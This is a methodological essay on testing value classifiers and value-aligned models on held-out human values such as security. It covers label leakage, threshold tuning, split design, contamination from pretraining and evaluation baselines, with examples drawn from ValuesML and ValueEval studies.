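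A deleted sentence can also return as context for another sentence. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso gave one version of their classifier the two preceding sentences along with their value labels. In training, these are the annotators' labels, so the model would receive security labels as input even if its own security output were masked. At test time, they come from an earlier classifier trained on all nineteen values. The researcher would have to remove security from these inputs and retrain the earlier classifier without it. Dropping the context would be simpler and would reduce performance only slightly, since adding it raised macro-F1 from 0.311 to 0.318.

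Annotators also miss values. Suppose 20 of the 900 sentences without a security label do express security. Deleting by label would leave them in the training data. To find them, the researcher can train a separate classifier on the full labels, run it over the 900 sentences and have someone read those with the highest scores. This use of the security labels is legitimate as long as the separate classifier is used for nothing else. But the search will miss some, because even the best classifiers get many security sentences wrong. Deleting every flagged sentence unread would save time, but it would also throw out many good examples of other values.

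### Finer and coarser labels

Many taxonomies have more than one level, and removing a value at one level may leave it intact at another. The categories in the ValueEval'23 data, for instance, are groups of finer values. *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), an entry in that year's competition, describes a system that compares each argument with the descriptions of the finer values, discards matches with a probability below 0.8 and reports the categories to which the remaining values belong. If a researcher removed the category label for security but trained such a system on the finer values, it would still return security by looking up their category. To prevent this, the researcher would also have to remove every finer value in the category.

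Coarser labels are harder to deal with. Suppose security has been removed, but the classifier still trains on the higher-order group conservation. A sentence labeled conservation but not tradition or conformity almost has to express security, so the conservation label reveals the removed value. Recalculating the label from the remaining values would wrongly mark sentences that express only security as "not conservation". It is better to mask the conservation label wherever security is the only reason for it. The researcher has to repeat this for each group that contains security, and there may be several. Yeste and Rosso use eight higher-order labels, which include self-protection and social focus as well as Schwartz's four groups.

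The coarsest label is whether a sentence expresses any value. Yeste and Rosso also used this label as a gate to decide which sentences reach the value classifier. A gate trained on the full labels learns from security sentences to let them through, but if the security labels are deleted first, it learns to block them, and even a perfect value classifier would then score badly on security. Researchers can do without the gate, since Yeste and Rosso's best gated model reached a macro-F1 of 0.313, compared with 0.311 for a plain classifier and 0.320 for one with added word-category features.

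A removed value can also get back into the training data through a closely related one, so "security" here covers both personal and societal security. Touché's definition of personal security includes a secured income and its definition of societal security includes employment, so the two share vocabulary. Excluding personal security as well should remove little extra training data, because according to Touché it is expected to appear mainly where a text describes individual experiences.

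Universalism: concern is also related to societal security, though less obviously, and belongs to a different higher-order group. Both can involve protecting a group such as women. Touché separates them by motive, which is averting a danger for security and helping out of empathy or a sense of justice for universalism. Two sentences about the same shelter for abused women could therefore get different labels. If security is held out but universalism: concern is not, a good deal of language about protection stays in the training data.

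### Definitions, prompts and examples

A value-conditioned model has to receive the name or definition of security during the test, so providing it then is not leakage, but including the definition or something close to it in the training data is.

Touché's definitions show how easily a removed value can get back into the training data. Removing both security values leaves seventeen definitions, four of which still mention security. The definition of face begins with "security and power", and both benevolence definitions refer to how the guidelines divide security. The definition of universalism: concern briefly describes societal security as preventing, averting or ending threats and preserving stability. Training a model on these texts therefore gives it a usable definition of the held-out value.

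Definitions of the retained values can mention the removed value to contrast it with them. Searching for the removed value's name and typical phrases finds these passages, and rewriting the definitions removes them. However, Touché included the contrasts because people confuse these values, so a model trained without the contrasts may confuse the retained values more often. The new definitions also no longer match the ones that annotators used.

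Prompts that list every value cause a different problem. Mishra and Morren used a prompt with all nineteen names and definitions, and so did Yeste and Rosso. This is harmless if the model isn't trained further, but if a researcher fine-tunes it with such a prompt and security is never among the correct answers, the model learns that security is always wrong. The researcher should leave security off the list during training and add it for the test. The test list will then be longer than any the model trained on, which may affect its answers. Varying which retained values appear on the list during training should reduce that effect.

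Few-shot examples, the solved cases in a prompt for the model to imitate, can also leak the held-out value. Mishra and Morren gave the model three sentences that expressed the target value and three that did not. They drew the negative examples from random sentences, sentences expressing a neighbouring value and sentences expressing an opposing one. In their published prompt for self-direction: thought, one negative example describes a laser system for dealing with military threats. It reads very much like a sentence expressing security, which lies roughly opposite self-direction on the circle of values. If security were held out, the prompt for self-direction would therefore still contain an example of security, chosen with the help of the security labels.

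A researcher should check the full annotation of every example before using such a prompt. The security sentences are easy to replace, but the prompt may then lose its most instructive contrasts. Losing a few examples should not matter much, because including examples raised GPT-3.5's score on Mishra and Morren's validation sentences from 0.57 to 0.63.

Word lists and reference texts need the same check. One resource Yeste and Rosso tested is a lexicon that links words and phrases to each of Schwartz's values, including security. Their collection of reference passages contains 19 definitions, 25 annotation guidelines and 14 passages on how values relate to or contrast with each other. Deleting only the definition of security would still leave guidelines about it, such as the one on how to tell personal from societal security.

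### Choices that use labelled security sentences

A model trained without any security examples can still benefit from security labels if a researcher uses them to make decisions about it. The most important of these decisions is probably the cut-off above which a score counts as "yes". Suppose a test set contains 1,000 sentences, 100 of which express security. A classifier trained without security examples ranks those 100 fairly well but gives them low scores. At a cut-off of 0.5, it finds 5 of them and wrongly flags 1 other sentence, for an F1 of 0.09. At 0.18, it finds 70 and wrongly flags 60, for an F1 of 0.61. The classifier is the same in both cases, so if a researcher picks 0.18 by looking at labelled security sentences, most of the 0.61 comes from using those labels.

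In their study of higher-order values, Yeste and Rosso raised macro-F1 on the pair social focus and personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57 by tuning the cut-offs alone. In their single-sentence study, the best shared cut-off for all nineteen values was between 0.15 and 0.30 for the four main classifiers, far below the usual 0.5. Tuning it helped more than any of the extra features did. Tuning made no real difference to detecting whether a sentence expresses any value, probably because that label is well balanced, with about half the sentences expressing one.

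A cut-off shared by all values depends only slightly on the labels for any one of them, but a separate cut-off for security depends entirely on security labels. One of Yeste and Rosso's procedures picks, for each value, the cut-off that finds the most true cases while keeping at least 40% of the positive answers correct. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023), another ValueEval'23 entry, tries every cut-off from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one with the highest F1.

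Choosing a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, is a smaller leak. Researchers often keep the checkpoint with the best macro-F1 on validation data. If that average still includes security, the held-out value, a difference of 0.2 in the F1 for security changes the average of the nineteen values by about 0.01. That is as much as Yeste and Rosso gained from any one of their extra features, and it is enough to decide between two close checkpoints. Yeste and Rosso's search for good training settings alone ran to 50 trials, so there are many to choose from. Using the lowest validation loss instead may select a different checkpoint, as *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* found, but security still affects the choice unless the researcher also leaves it out of the loss.

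People choose prompts in the same way. Doing so with labelled security sentences would break the split, and Mishra and Morren's results suggest it might not improve the test score. On their validation sentences, GPT-3.5 with examples scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with a list of definitions scored 0.48. On the test set the order reversed, with 0.23 for GPT-3.5 and 0.25 for GPT-4o. Their most likely explanation is that the two sets differed in their words and their mix of values. They had selected the validation sentences so that about half expressed the value in question, while most values are rare in the test set. The GPT-3.5 predictions for one value were also incomplete.

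These leaks leave no trace in the trained model. Detecting them requires checking the record of every tuning decision to see which labels it used. Xian and colleagues recommend making such decisions on a separate set of classes, used for neither training nor testing. For one dataset of fifty kinds of animal, they trained on 27 classes, tuned on 13 and tested on 10. With nineteen values, a researcher could train on fourteen, tune on three and test on two. The cut-off would then be chosen to work for values without training examples. But the model would train on three fewer values, and three is a small number to base tuning decisions on.

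### Synthetic data and judges

Researchers who lack labelled texts often ask a language model to write them. Suppose they remove security from their corpus and then ask a model for 500 sentences that express tradition. Some will probably resemble this invented example: "Our grandparents knew their neighbours, and that is what kept the village safe." The sentence expresses tradition, but it also puts unlabelled security content back into the training data. Having a language model label existing texts with all nineteen values is worse, because the labels then include the held-out value.

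The same thing can happen with aligners, which often train on pairs of answers ranked by a judge model. Suppose the judge is asked to prefer the answer that gives more weight to tradition. In 300 of 1,000 pairs, only the preferred answer also appeals to safety, while in 100 pairs only the rejected answer does. Training on these pairs will push the model towards security, even though the judge was asked only about tradition.

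People can find such a tilt by labeling a sample of the preferred and rejected answers for security and comparing the two rates. Dropping 200 of the 300 pairs would balance the counts but discard a fifth of the data. Using one model to both filter the training data and grade the test is also risky, because the aligner may have learned to produce answers that this model rates highly. Human grades on part of the test would reveal this, although they are expensive. No published work seems to measure how large these effects are for held-out values. Until some does, anyone running a test that relies on synthetic data should report what share of that data expresses the held-out value.

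### What pretraining already covered

Everything so far concerns data the researcher controls. But nearly all value classifiers and aligners start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, which very likely included discussions of Schwartz's theory and the moral foundations.

The same problem arose earlier in image recognition. Researchers on zero-shot learning divided a dataset's classes into training and test classes, but they converted the images into vectors with a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Xian and colleagues found that the 1,000 ImageNet classes used in pretraining included most of the supposedly unseen test classes in two datasets. 6 of the 10 test classes in a dataset of animals were among them, including chimpanzee, leopard and giant panda, as were 7 of the 12 in a smaller dataset of animals and objects.

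All the methods Xian and colleagues tried were more accurate on test classes that also occurred in the pretraining set, so they drew up new splits without such classes. On the animal dataset, the accuracy of all thirteen methods fell, by about 16 percentage points on average. The method that had ranked first with 80.6% dropped to ninth with 53.0%.

Part of the fall may have occurred because the new splits had different test classes, which may have been harder. On the dataset where 7 of the 12 classes overlapped, average accuracy hardly changed, even though the overlap was about as large. So the 16 points are not a clean measure of the leak. The leak is still worth taking seriously, because accuracy was higher on the overlapping classes and fell a lot on the animals.

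*A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) applies a stricter rule for video, excluding test classes that look like a pretraining class or have a similar meaning, even if the names differ. The equivalent for values would be to exclude security as a test category if pretraining covered "public safety" or "law and order".

Researchers can't hold a value out of a language model's pretraining text the way they can hold a class out of ImageNet. ImageNet has a list of classes that anyone can check, but pretraining text has no such list of values, and safety appears everywhere in it. Researchers can only test what the model has already learned. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this for 21 models and four questionnaires, including a forty-item one on Schwartz's values and one on the moral foundations.

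Zhang and colleagues gave the models each questionnaire item with the list of possible values. The models matched items to Schwartz's ten values with an average F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.10 for guessing, and to the five moral foundations with an average of 0.95, compared with 0.20 for guessing. GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, scored 0.96 and 0.97 respectively. This is strong evidence that current models can recognise these categories without further training. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, since a person who had never seen the questionnaire could also match an item about safe surroundings to security.

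Two other tests checked more directly whether the models had memorized the wording. The researchers hid the most important word of each item and asked the models to supply it. The models got it right 57% of the time for Schwartz's questionnaire and 35% for the moral foundations items. These figures are hard to interpret because a model can guess some of the words without having memorized them, and nobody has a modern model that was certainly not trained on the items to use for comparison.

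The models were asked to reproduce items from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. On average, their versions were less similar to the real items than a plain definition of the value was (0.37 against 0.41 for Schwartz's questionnaire, and 0.17 against 0.30 for the moral foundations), so most of these models can't recite the questionnaires. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a similarity of 0.95 on the moral foundations, but it declined about 97% of the requests, so the figure comes from about three answers. GPT-5 is a better-supported exception. It reached 0.54 on Schwartz's questionnaire and got 88% of the hidden words right.

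Han and colleagues also asked the models to choose the answer that would produce a given score. On Schwartz's questionnaire, the models missed the target by only 0.35 points on average, while random answers would miss by about 2.2. This result is more troubling for aligners. If a model can identify which answers signal a high regard for security, its questionnaire score for a held-out value may reflect that ability and be a poor guide to how it would advise a town on cameras. Larger models within a family also tended to score higher on these tests, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones have probably learned the questionnaires at least as well.

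Pretraining data is more likely to contain descriptions of a value such as security than the annotators' labels for the test sentences. Touché's definitions are public, while the ValuesML licence forbids redistribution. Many of the news articles may still be in the pretraining data without their labels.

With a pretrained model, "never seen" can only mean "never seen in this training stage". A practical remedy is to compare the model's scores before and after that stage, which is also necessary for aligners. If a model scores 0.40 on security before training on the other values and 0.45 afterwards, the training can account for at most the 0.05 difference. This comparison requires one extra evaluation and supports a narrower claim. Renamed or invented values can further reduce the influence of pretraining, but only to the extent that the model can't connect them with values it learned in pretraining.

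## Choosing which values to remove together

Training data with no security labels or definitions still includes power, tradition and self-direction, which are each related to security. A researcher can remove some of these related values too. This makes the test stricter, but it leaves less training data and changes what a good score means.

The table lists the main options, using security as the held-out value where the split needs one. The figures for training data removed are for ValuesML and follow from the label frequencies that Yeste and Rosso give for its 44,758 training sentences in their study of higher-order values. "Up to" marks a sum over several labels, which counts a sentence twice if it has two of them.

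| Removed from training | Claim that a good score supports | Training runs | Training sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alone | The model can handle a new value after training on all the related ones | One per value tested | Up to 11.0% |
| Three random values | The model can handle a typical new value | One per draw | About 9% on average, but anywhere from 2% to 21% |
| Security and its neighbours (power, face, conformity, tradition) | The model doesn't need similar values in training | One per value tested | Up to 31.1% |
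| Security and its opposites (self-direction, stimulation) | The model doesn't need opposing values in training | One per value tested | Up to 18.5% |
| Security, its neighbours and its opposites | The model needs neither | One per value tested | Up to 38.6% |
| All of conservation | The model can handle a whole region of the circle | Four to cover all the groups | 20.9% |
| All binding foundations | The model can get from protecting individuals to protecting groups | One, or two with the reverse split | Three of the five foundations |
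| All Schwartz values, with training on moral foundations | The model's ability isn't tied to one taxonomy | One | All Schwartz-labelled sentences |

Each of these also requires a run on all the values for comparison.

The percentages are shares of all sentences, but about half of the sentences express no value, so each split removes a larger share of those that do. Removing conservation deletes 41% of the value-expressing sentences, and removing security with its neighbours deletes between 55% and 60%. Removing humility alone deletes only about 107 training sentences, but the test set has only about 31 sentences for scoring humility.

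Removing values at random prevents researchers from picking the ones on which their model happens to do well. But it usually leaves values closely related to the held-out one in training, and a simple model of the circle shows how much that matters.

### What the other values reveal

Place Schwartz's ten values on a circle of nine equal wedges, 40 degrees apart, with conformity and tradition sharing one. Each person is an arrow from the centre, and the importance they attach to a value is how far the arrow reaches in that value's direction. With security at 0 degrees, a person's score on a value at angle θ is

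*s*(θ) = *a* cos θ + *b* sin θ,

where *a* is their security score and *b* is their position on the axis at right angles to it. Now suppose a researcher knows each retained value with one unit of independent noise and estimates *a* by least squares. If the retained values lie symmetrically around security, the terms in *b* cancel, and the standard error of the estimate is

error = 1 / √(Σ cos² θᵢ),

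where the sum runs over the retained wedges. Power and conformity/tradition, at 40 degrees, add 0.587 each. Achievement and benevolence, at 80 degrees, add only 0.030 each. Hedonism and universalism, at 120 degrees, add 0.250 each, and stimulation and self-direction, at 160 degrees, add 0.883 each. All eight together add up to 3.5, which gives an error of 0.53.

| Removed along with security | Sum of squared cosines | Error |
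|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| Achievement, hedonism, benevolence, universalism | 2.94 | 0.58 |
| Neighbours: power, conformity/tradition | 2.33 | 0.66 |
| Neighbours, achievement and benevolence | 2.27 | 0.66 |
| Opposites: self-direction, stimulation | 1.73 | 0.76 |
| Neighbours and opposites | 0.56 | 1.34 |

Measuring security directly once, with the same noise, would give an error of 1. In every row but the last, the retained values therefore estimate a person's security score more accurately than a direct measurement would.

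A value's opposites are as informative about it as its neighbours. In this layout, security's opposites are slightly more informative, because they lie 20 degrees from its exact opposite, while its neighbours lie 40 degrees from it. Widening the removed block around security therefore hardly helps. Removing achievement and benevolence as well as the neighbours takes out more than half of the circle, but the error stays at 0.66 because the opposites are still there.

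No split in a two-dimensional structure removes all the information, because any two values that aren't on the same line through the centre determine both *a* and *b*, apart from noise. Even if the researcher keeps only achievement and benevolence, the error is 4.07, and repeated measurements would reduce it. If people's security scores have a standard deviation of one unit, the four values retained in the strictest split (the last row of the table) still account for 36% of the variance in those scores, compared with 78% for all eight.

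Random removal does poorly by this standard. If a researcher removes security and two of the other eight wedges at random, only one of the 28 possible pairs contains both of security's neighbours.

### Where the circle misleads

The calculation assumes that every retained value has a score that can be high or low, but labels on texts record only whether a value is present. A sentence without a self-direction label is usually about something else, not an argument against self-direction, and is no more likely than any other sentence to express security. The "constrained" label in ValuesML comes closer to a low score, but a complaint that a law restricts freedom is not an appeal to security. A text classifier should therefore learn much less about a removed value from its opposing values than the table suggests.

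A rough correction is to count only the retained values within 90 degrees of security. The error is then 0.90 if the researcher removes security alone and 4.07 if the researcher also removes its neighbours. On this assumption, removing the neighbours accounts for nearly all the increase in a classifier's error, and removing the opposites mainly wastes data. Aligners differ because their training often ranks one value above another. An answer that puts personal freedom last tends to put something like security first, so a model can learn about security from examples of self-direction.

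Real values also vary along more than two dimensions. In the model, security is only a direction on the circle, so enough measurements of other values would determine it exactly. But part of a person's concern for safety is probably unrelated to their other values and can't be inferred from them, which makes the retained values less informative than the calculation implies.

The calculation also assumes that the system knows where security lies on the circle. A model trained without security examples has to infer this from the definition or its pretraining. The errors in the table are therefore the lowest achievable from the retained scores alone. They are useful for ranking the splits, but they don't predict how well a particular model will do. For that ranking to hold in a given dataset, the measured correlations should at least roughly follow the circle.

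### Why a higher-order group is an imperfect block

Removing a whole higher-order group can still leave some of a value's relatives in training. Security, for example, is at the edge of conservation, next to power, which belongs to self-enhancement. If a researcher removes only conservation, power stays in training.

The retained wedges are then no longer symmetric around security, so the calculation needs the general formula:

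error² = Σ sin² θᵢ / (Σ cos² θᵢ · Σ sin² θᵢ − (Σ sin θᵢ cos θᵢ)²).

Removing the entire conservation group gives an error of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for removing security's two neighbours, one on each side. Removing the whole group is therefore a weaker test of security.

Any block on a circle has this problem at both ends. In the mapping that Yeste and Rosso use for the nineteen values, conservation runs from face through the two security values, tradition and the two conformity values to humility. Tradition is in the middle, with three removed values on either side. Personal security has only face between it and power over resources, which stays in training. A researcher should report each value separately, because an average over the group would mix a strict test of tradition with a much looser one of personal security. Tradition, the best-protected value, is also rare, with only about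 200 test sentences.

Groups also overlap. Hedonism is part of both openness and self-enhancement, so a researcher who removes openness but keeps hedonism leaves some of openness in training. In the same mapping, face and humility also belong to two of the four groups each. The simplest rule is to remove a shared value whenever either of its groups is removed. A researcher who removes each group in turn then holds out all three shared values twice and gets two scores for each. Removing hedonism takes little out of the training data, since it appears in less than 1% of sentences.

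How many steps count as "neighbouring" also depends on the taxonomy. On the ten-value circle, one step from security covers all of power, conformity and tradition. On the nineteen-value circle, it covers only face and tradition, which together appear in about 3% of training sentences. If a paper reports removing "the adjacent values" without listing them, the test may therefore have been either strict or weak.

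### Clusters and buffers in other sciences

Materials scientists have a similar problem with related data. They tend to measure many small variations on a few successful materials, so a random split puts near-copies of the test materials into training. *Citrine Informatics* (2026), which covers a company's platform for developing materials, warns that random splits can overstate how well a model would perform in a real search for new materials.

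The usual remedy is leave-one-cluster-out testing, which *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* (2020) credits to Meredig and colleagues. An algorithm groups similar materials into clusters. The researcher trains a model on all clusters but one, tests it on the remaining cluster, and repeats this for each cluster. *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation* (Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cuprates, a family of superconductors. A model that can predict cuprate superconductors without having trained on any is more likely to help find new classes of superconductor.

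These clusters group materials by their features. For sentences, the equivalent would be holding out whole topics. *Big-Data Science in Porous Materials* also describes a variant that splits the data by the property the model has to predict, and this is closer to removing a value.

The method's main weakness is uneven cluster sizes. Durdy and colleagues point out that clusters can differ in size by orders of magnitude, so a low score may only mean that the model had little data left to train on. They make the sizes more even by transforming the data before clustering. This can't be done with value categories because the taxonomy sets their boundaries, and their sizes also differ widely. Societal security has about 37 times as many training sentences as humility.

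A researcher can instead add a control run that removes about as much data from values further away. Removing security's neighbours takes out up to 20.1% of the training sentences on top of security itself. Removing achievement, hedonism, benevolence and universalism takes out up to 19.6%, and on the circle it raises the error only from 0.53 to 0.58. Suppose the F1 for security is 0.30 without the neighbours and 0.38 in the control run. Then the loss of the neighbours, rather than the smaller training set, probably explains most of the 0.08 difference. If both runs score 0.30 and removing security alone gives 0.38, the shortage of data is the more likely cause of the drop.

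Ecologists have worked out more precisely how much to remove. Observations made close together tend to be alike, so a model tested on observations near its training data looks better than it is. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) compares two ways to prevent this. Blocked cross-validation holds out a whole block of the map at a time. Buffered leave-one-out tests on only one point at a time, and removes both that point and everything within a certain distance of it from training.

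Removing a higher-order group of values is like holding out a block of cells from spatial data. Removing security with its neighbours and then scoring only security is like leaving a buffer around a test cell. In a simulation of species on a 50 by 50 grid, prediction errors in cells up to about 10 cells apart were similar. A buffer that wide gave a good estimate of the model's true error, but blocks had to be substantially larger to do as well. This is probably because cells near the edge of a block still have close neighbours in training. Security does too when conservation is removed, because it is at the edge of that group.

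A buffer can also be too wide. In another of their simulations, with 50 related species, similarity extended only to about 0.5 units of evolutionary distance, and a buffer of 1.0 made the model look worse than it was. A researcher who removes half of the taxonomy to be safe could likewise underestimate a model. Which values to remove also depends on how the model will be used. A developer who will always train on power and tradition, and only wants to add security later, learns more from removing security alone.

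One way to find the right width is to widen the buffer until the score stops falling. Roberts and colleagues did something similar with position records from 43 elk. Their model of where elk choose to be looked outstanding when they split the records at random, but did clearly worse when they held out whole animals. The score didn't fall further when they also kept the home ranges of the training and test animals from overlapping, so they concluded that holding out whole animals was enough.

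A score that keeps falling as more values are removed is harder to interpret. In a study of where Douglas firs grow, errors more than about 220 kilometres apart showed almost no similarity, but accuracy kept falling at much larger distances. The researchers' preferred explanation is that the relationships differ between distant regions. For values, a continuing fall could mean that the model was still relying on related values, or that the remaining values are too unlike security for the model to learn much about it from them.

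A buffer also cannot always make training and test data independent. Roberts and colleagues note that no arrangement of blocks can do so if observations stay similar over more than half the extent of the data. Survey scores on Schwartz's circle come close to this case, since even scores for the value farthest from security help predict scores for security.

### Partly and fully unseen labels

The splits also differ in how much labelled data for the task the model gets. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) distinguishes two cases. With partly unseen labels, the model trains on some labels from a list and is tested on the whole list. With fully unseen labels, it gets no labelled data for the task. Every split in the first table except the last has partly unseen labels.

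Yin and colleagues used a design that also saves training runs when testing values. They divided each list of labels into two halves and trained one model on each half, so two runs gave every label a score as an unseen label. When their pretrained entailment model assigned texts to ten topics, it got 52.1% right in one run and 45.3% in the other on the topics missing from training, compared with 70.9% and 77.3% on the topics it had trained on. With no topic training, it got 37.9% right over all ten, so training on half of the topics seems to have helped with the other half.

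Emotion classification is probably a better guide to value classification than topic classification is, since the model has to decide what a text expresses rather than what it is about. After training on half of the emotions, the same model had an F1 of 0.27 on the unseen emotions in one run and 0.21 in the other, compared with 0.22 on all emotions without that training. The training therefore helped very little with the unseen emotions.

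Even these figures may overstate how well the model handles unseen labels. The halves were made by taking every other label from each list, which put shame in one and guilt in the other, so the model could train on shame and then be tested on guilt as an "unseen" emotion. The researchers also made it harder for the model to choose a seen label over an unseen one, and they decided how much harder using data that included the unseen labels, which leaked information about those labels into the test.

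For values, each half should be a continuous stretch of the circle, not every other value around it. Two of the broader groups in Yeste and Rosso's mapping nearly fit this. Self-protection contains achievement, power, face, security, tradition, conformity and humility. Growth contains all the other values, plus achievement and humility. Removing self-protection removes both of security's neighbours and leaves its opposites, which gives an error of 0.66 on the circle. It deletes 35.2% of the training sentences, while removing growth deletes 25.6%. The moral foundations divide naturally into binding and individualising ones, but a model trained only on the individualising ones, care and fairness, has little to generalise from.

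If a model trains on moral foundations and is tested on Schwartz's values, those values are somewhere between partly and fully unseen, because the model gets no Schwartz labels but does train on a closely related task. Chen and colleagues ran a version of this test with a prompt they had developed on the moral foundations. In their collection, every Schwartz dataset also comes from a new source, such as arguments or answers by language models, so a poor score could be due to the new kind of text rather than the new values.

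A good average score is ambiguous because Schwartz's values overlap in meaning with the five moral foundations. Care resembles benevolence, and authority resembles conformity, so a model could do well on average by treating the two values in each pair as the same. Hedonism, stimulation and security have no close counterpart among the foundations. Researchers should report those scores separately, because they are better evidence that a model can handle values removed from its training.

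### Which splits to run

With a small budget, four runs on one frequent value are worth more than one run on each of four values. Societal security is a good choice because it has about 1,150 test sentences. The researcher should train on

- all the values;
- all except the two security values;
- all except security and its neighbours;
- all except security, achievement, hedonism, benevolence and universalism, as the control for the smaller training set.

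For an aligner, a fifth run should remove the neighbours and the opposites together. For a classifier, it would be better to add two runs, one removing the growth half of the values and the other removing the self-protection half, so that every value gets at least one score while held out.

With a large budget, the researcher can repeat the second, third and fourth runs for each of the nine wedges, choosing the neighbours and control values to match. Adding a run on all the values, one for each of the four higher-order groups and one that trains on moral foundations brings the total to 33. Each run should be repeated from three random starting points, which makes 99. Yeste and Rosso used only one starting point, so they treated differences of less than one or two points of F1 with caution, and the effect of removing a neighbour may well be that small. All their runs fit on a single graphics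 card with 8 GB of memory, so 99 runs are realistic for a classifier of that size. They probably aren't for an aligner built on a large language model, and repeating the five runs on security with different starting points would be a better use of the money.

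## Testing classifiers on removed values

Suppose a classifier trained without security labels reaches an F1 of 0.30 on societal security. To tell whether it has learned anything general, a researcher has to compare that score with the scores from guessing, from the same model before training, from using the answer for a closely related value, and from a model trained on every value.

### What to compare the score with

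F1 has no fixed chance level. A guesser that ignores the text and answers "yes" with probability *p* finds a share *p* of the true cases. Its "yes" answers are right at the rate *r*, the share of sentences that express the value. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*),

which rises with *p*. Societal security occurs in 8.64% of ValuesML sentences. Guessing "yes" at that same rate, which is the random baseline that Chen and colleagues use, gives 0.09. Tossing a coin gives 0.15, and always answering "yes" gives 0.16. No guesser can beat always answering "yes", so that is the chance score to compare with. It also depends on the test set. If a researcher balances the test set so that half the sentences express security, it rises to 0.67.

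Published classifiers sometimes score barely higher than always answering "yes", or score lower. Senthilkumar, Homayounirad and Siebert (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify the Values Behind Arguments*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo which of twenty value categories motivated each of 503 arguments, without showing it any examples. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for always answering "yes" and 0.34 for a fine-tuned BERT, a smaller, older language model. They also merged the categories into two, growth and self-protection. GPT-3.5-turbo then scored 0.54, while always answering "yes" scored 0.96, because most arguments had both labels and the model nearly always picked one.

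F1 also depends heavily on the cut-off, as the earlier example showed, so a classifier can rank sentences well and still have a low F1. The area under the curve (AUC) measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen security sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sentence without security. Guessing gives 0.5 however rare the value is, so AUC is better than F1 for comparing results across values. AUC requires a numerical score for each answer, which some commercial language models don't provide.

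The before-and-after comparison recommended earlier matters most, because training can make a model worse. Both versions of the model should get the same definition of security. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on texts labelled with the five moral foundations and tested it on four datasets from other sources. With 50 or 300 training examples, it often did worse than with none. Even when they used 30,000, the model without fine-tuning still did best in 12 of the 20 combinations of foundation and dataset. This experiment tested the model on new texts but on the same foundations it was trained on. The losses might well be larger on a foundation missing from training.

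The proxy baseline takes the prediction for the closest retained value and uses it as the answer for the held-out one. If the classifier does no better on security than its own answers for conformity to rules would, it may have learned nothing that goes beyond conformity to rules. In the notation used earlier for label counts, a perfect classifier for value *i* that is scored on value *j* gets

F1 = 2*n*ᵢⱼ / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ).

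If conformity to rules and societal security overlapped in ValuesML only as often as chance predicts, they would share about 397 sentences, and using the conformity label as a proxy for security would score 0.07. That is lower than the score for always answering "yes", so the yes-or-no label is too weak a proxy on single sentences. The classifier's numerical score for conformity, with a cut-off chosen in the same way as for security, is a better proxy because a sentence about border checks may fall below the conformity cut-off but still score much higher for conformity than a sentence about football.

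A researcher should use the data, not Schwartz's circle, to find the value closest to the removed one. Chen and colleagues correlated the labels of ten values in a collection of arguments. Hedonism and stimulation, which are neighbours on the circle, had the highest correlation, at 0.32. Security and self-direction had the second highest, at 0.21, even though they lie almost opposite each other. A researcher can simply try every retained value as a proxy and keep the best one. Using the security labels to make this choice does no harm, because it only makes the baseline harder to beat.

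There is some evidence that classifiers exaggerate the links between values. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2023), in *A Discussion on Open Issues Regarding Human Value Detection in Arguments*, compared the predictions of their system SuperASKE with the annotators' labels. They found seven correlated pairs of values in the predictions and three in the labels, and the correlations were stronger in the predictions. A classifier that exaggerates these links could do well on a removed value by treating it as another value.

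A model trained on all the values shows how much there was to gain. Let *B* be the score of the untrained model, *H* the score with security held out, and *F* the score after training on everything. Then

(*H* − *B*) / (*F* − *B*)

is the share of the possible gain that the classifier achieved without any security examples. If the three scores are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.46, it is a third. The ratio is meaningless when *F* is close to *B*, and humility is not the only value that is too hard for the test to be worth running. Moosavi Monazzah and Eetemadi (2023), in *Prodicus at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, trained RoBERTa, another small language model, on all twenty categories in the ValueEval'23 competition. On three of them (stimulation, dependability and objectivity) it scored lower than always answering "yes".

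### Scoring held-out and retained values together

The test set should include every kind of sentence, and the classifier should give an answer for every value. A test set with only security sentences and sentences that express no value leaves out the hardest cases, which are sentences that express other values. Suppose a full test set has 100 security sentences, 500 that express no value and 400 that express other values. The classifier flags 70 of the security sentences, 20 of the sentences without a value and 110 of the sentences that express other values. Most of those 110 are about rules and order. The classifier's F1 is 0.47 on the full test set, but 0.74 when the 400 sentences that express other values are left out.

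Researchers on zero-shot learning call this the generalised setting. Ferrara and colleagues describe it as one where a classifier has to distinguish examples of classes it has seen from examples of unseen ones. Chao and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that image recognition methods do badly in this setting because they assign most images of unseen classes to classes they were trained on.

Value classifiers have the same bias for two reasons. During training, sentences about border checks are often labeled "conformity to rules" and never "security", so the model learns to give them a high conformity score. The definition of security also never appears in a training pair whose correct answer is "yes", so security scores will tend to be low even if the model represents the definition accurately.

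Chao and colleagues' remedy, calibrated stacking, subtracts a constant γ from the scores of all the classes seen in training and then chooses the class with the highest score. Suppose a model has to pick one value for the smuggling sentence and gives conformity 0.60 and security 0.45. With γ at 0.20, conformity drops to 0.40 and the model picks security. But a sentence that does express conformity might get the same two scores, and the model would then mislabel it. A larger γ therefore favors accuracy on the held-out values over accuracy on the retained ones.

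The usual summary of the two is their harmonic mean, which Xian and colleagues recommended for image recognition:

2*RU* / (*R* + *U*),

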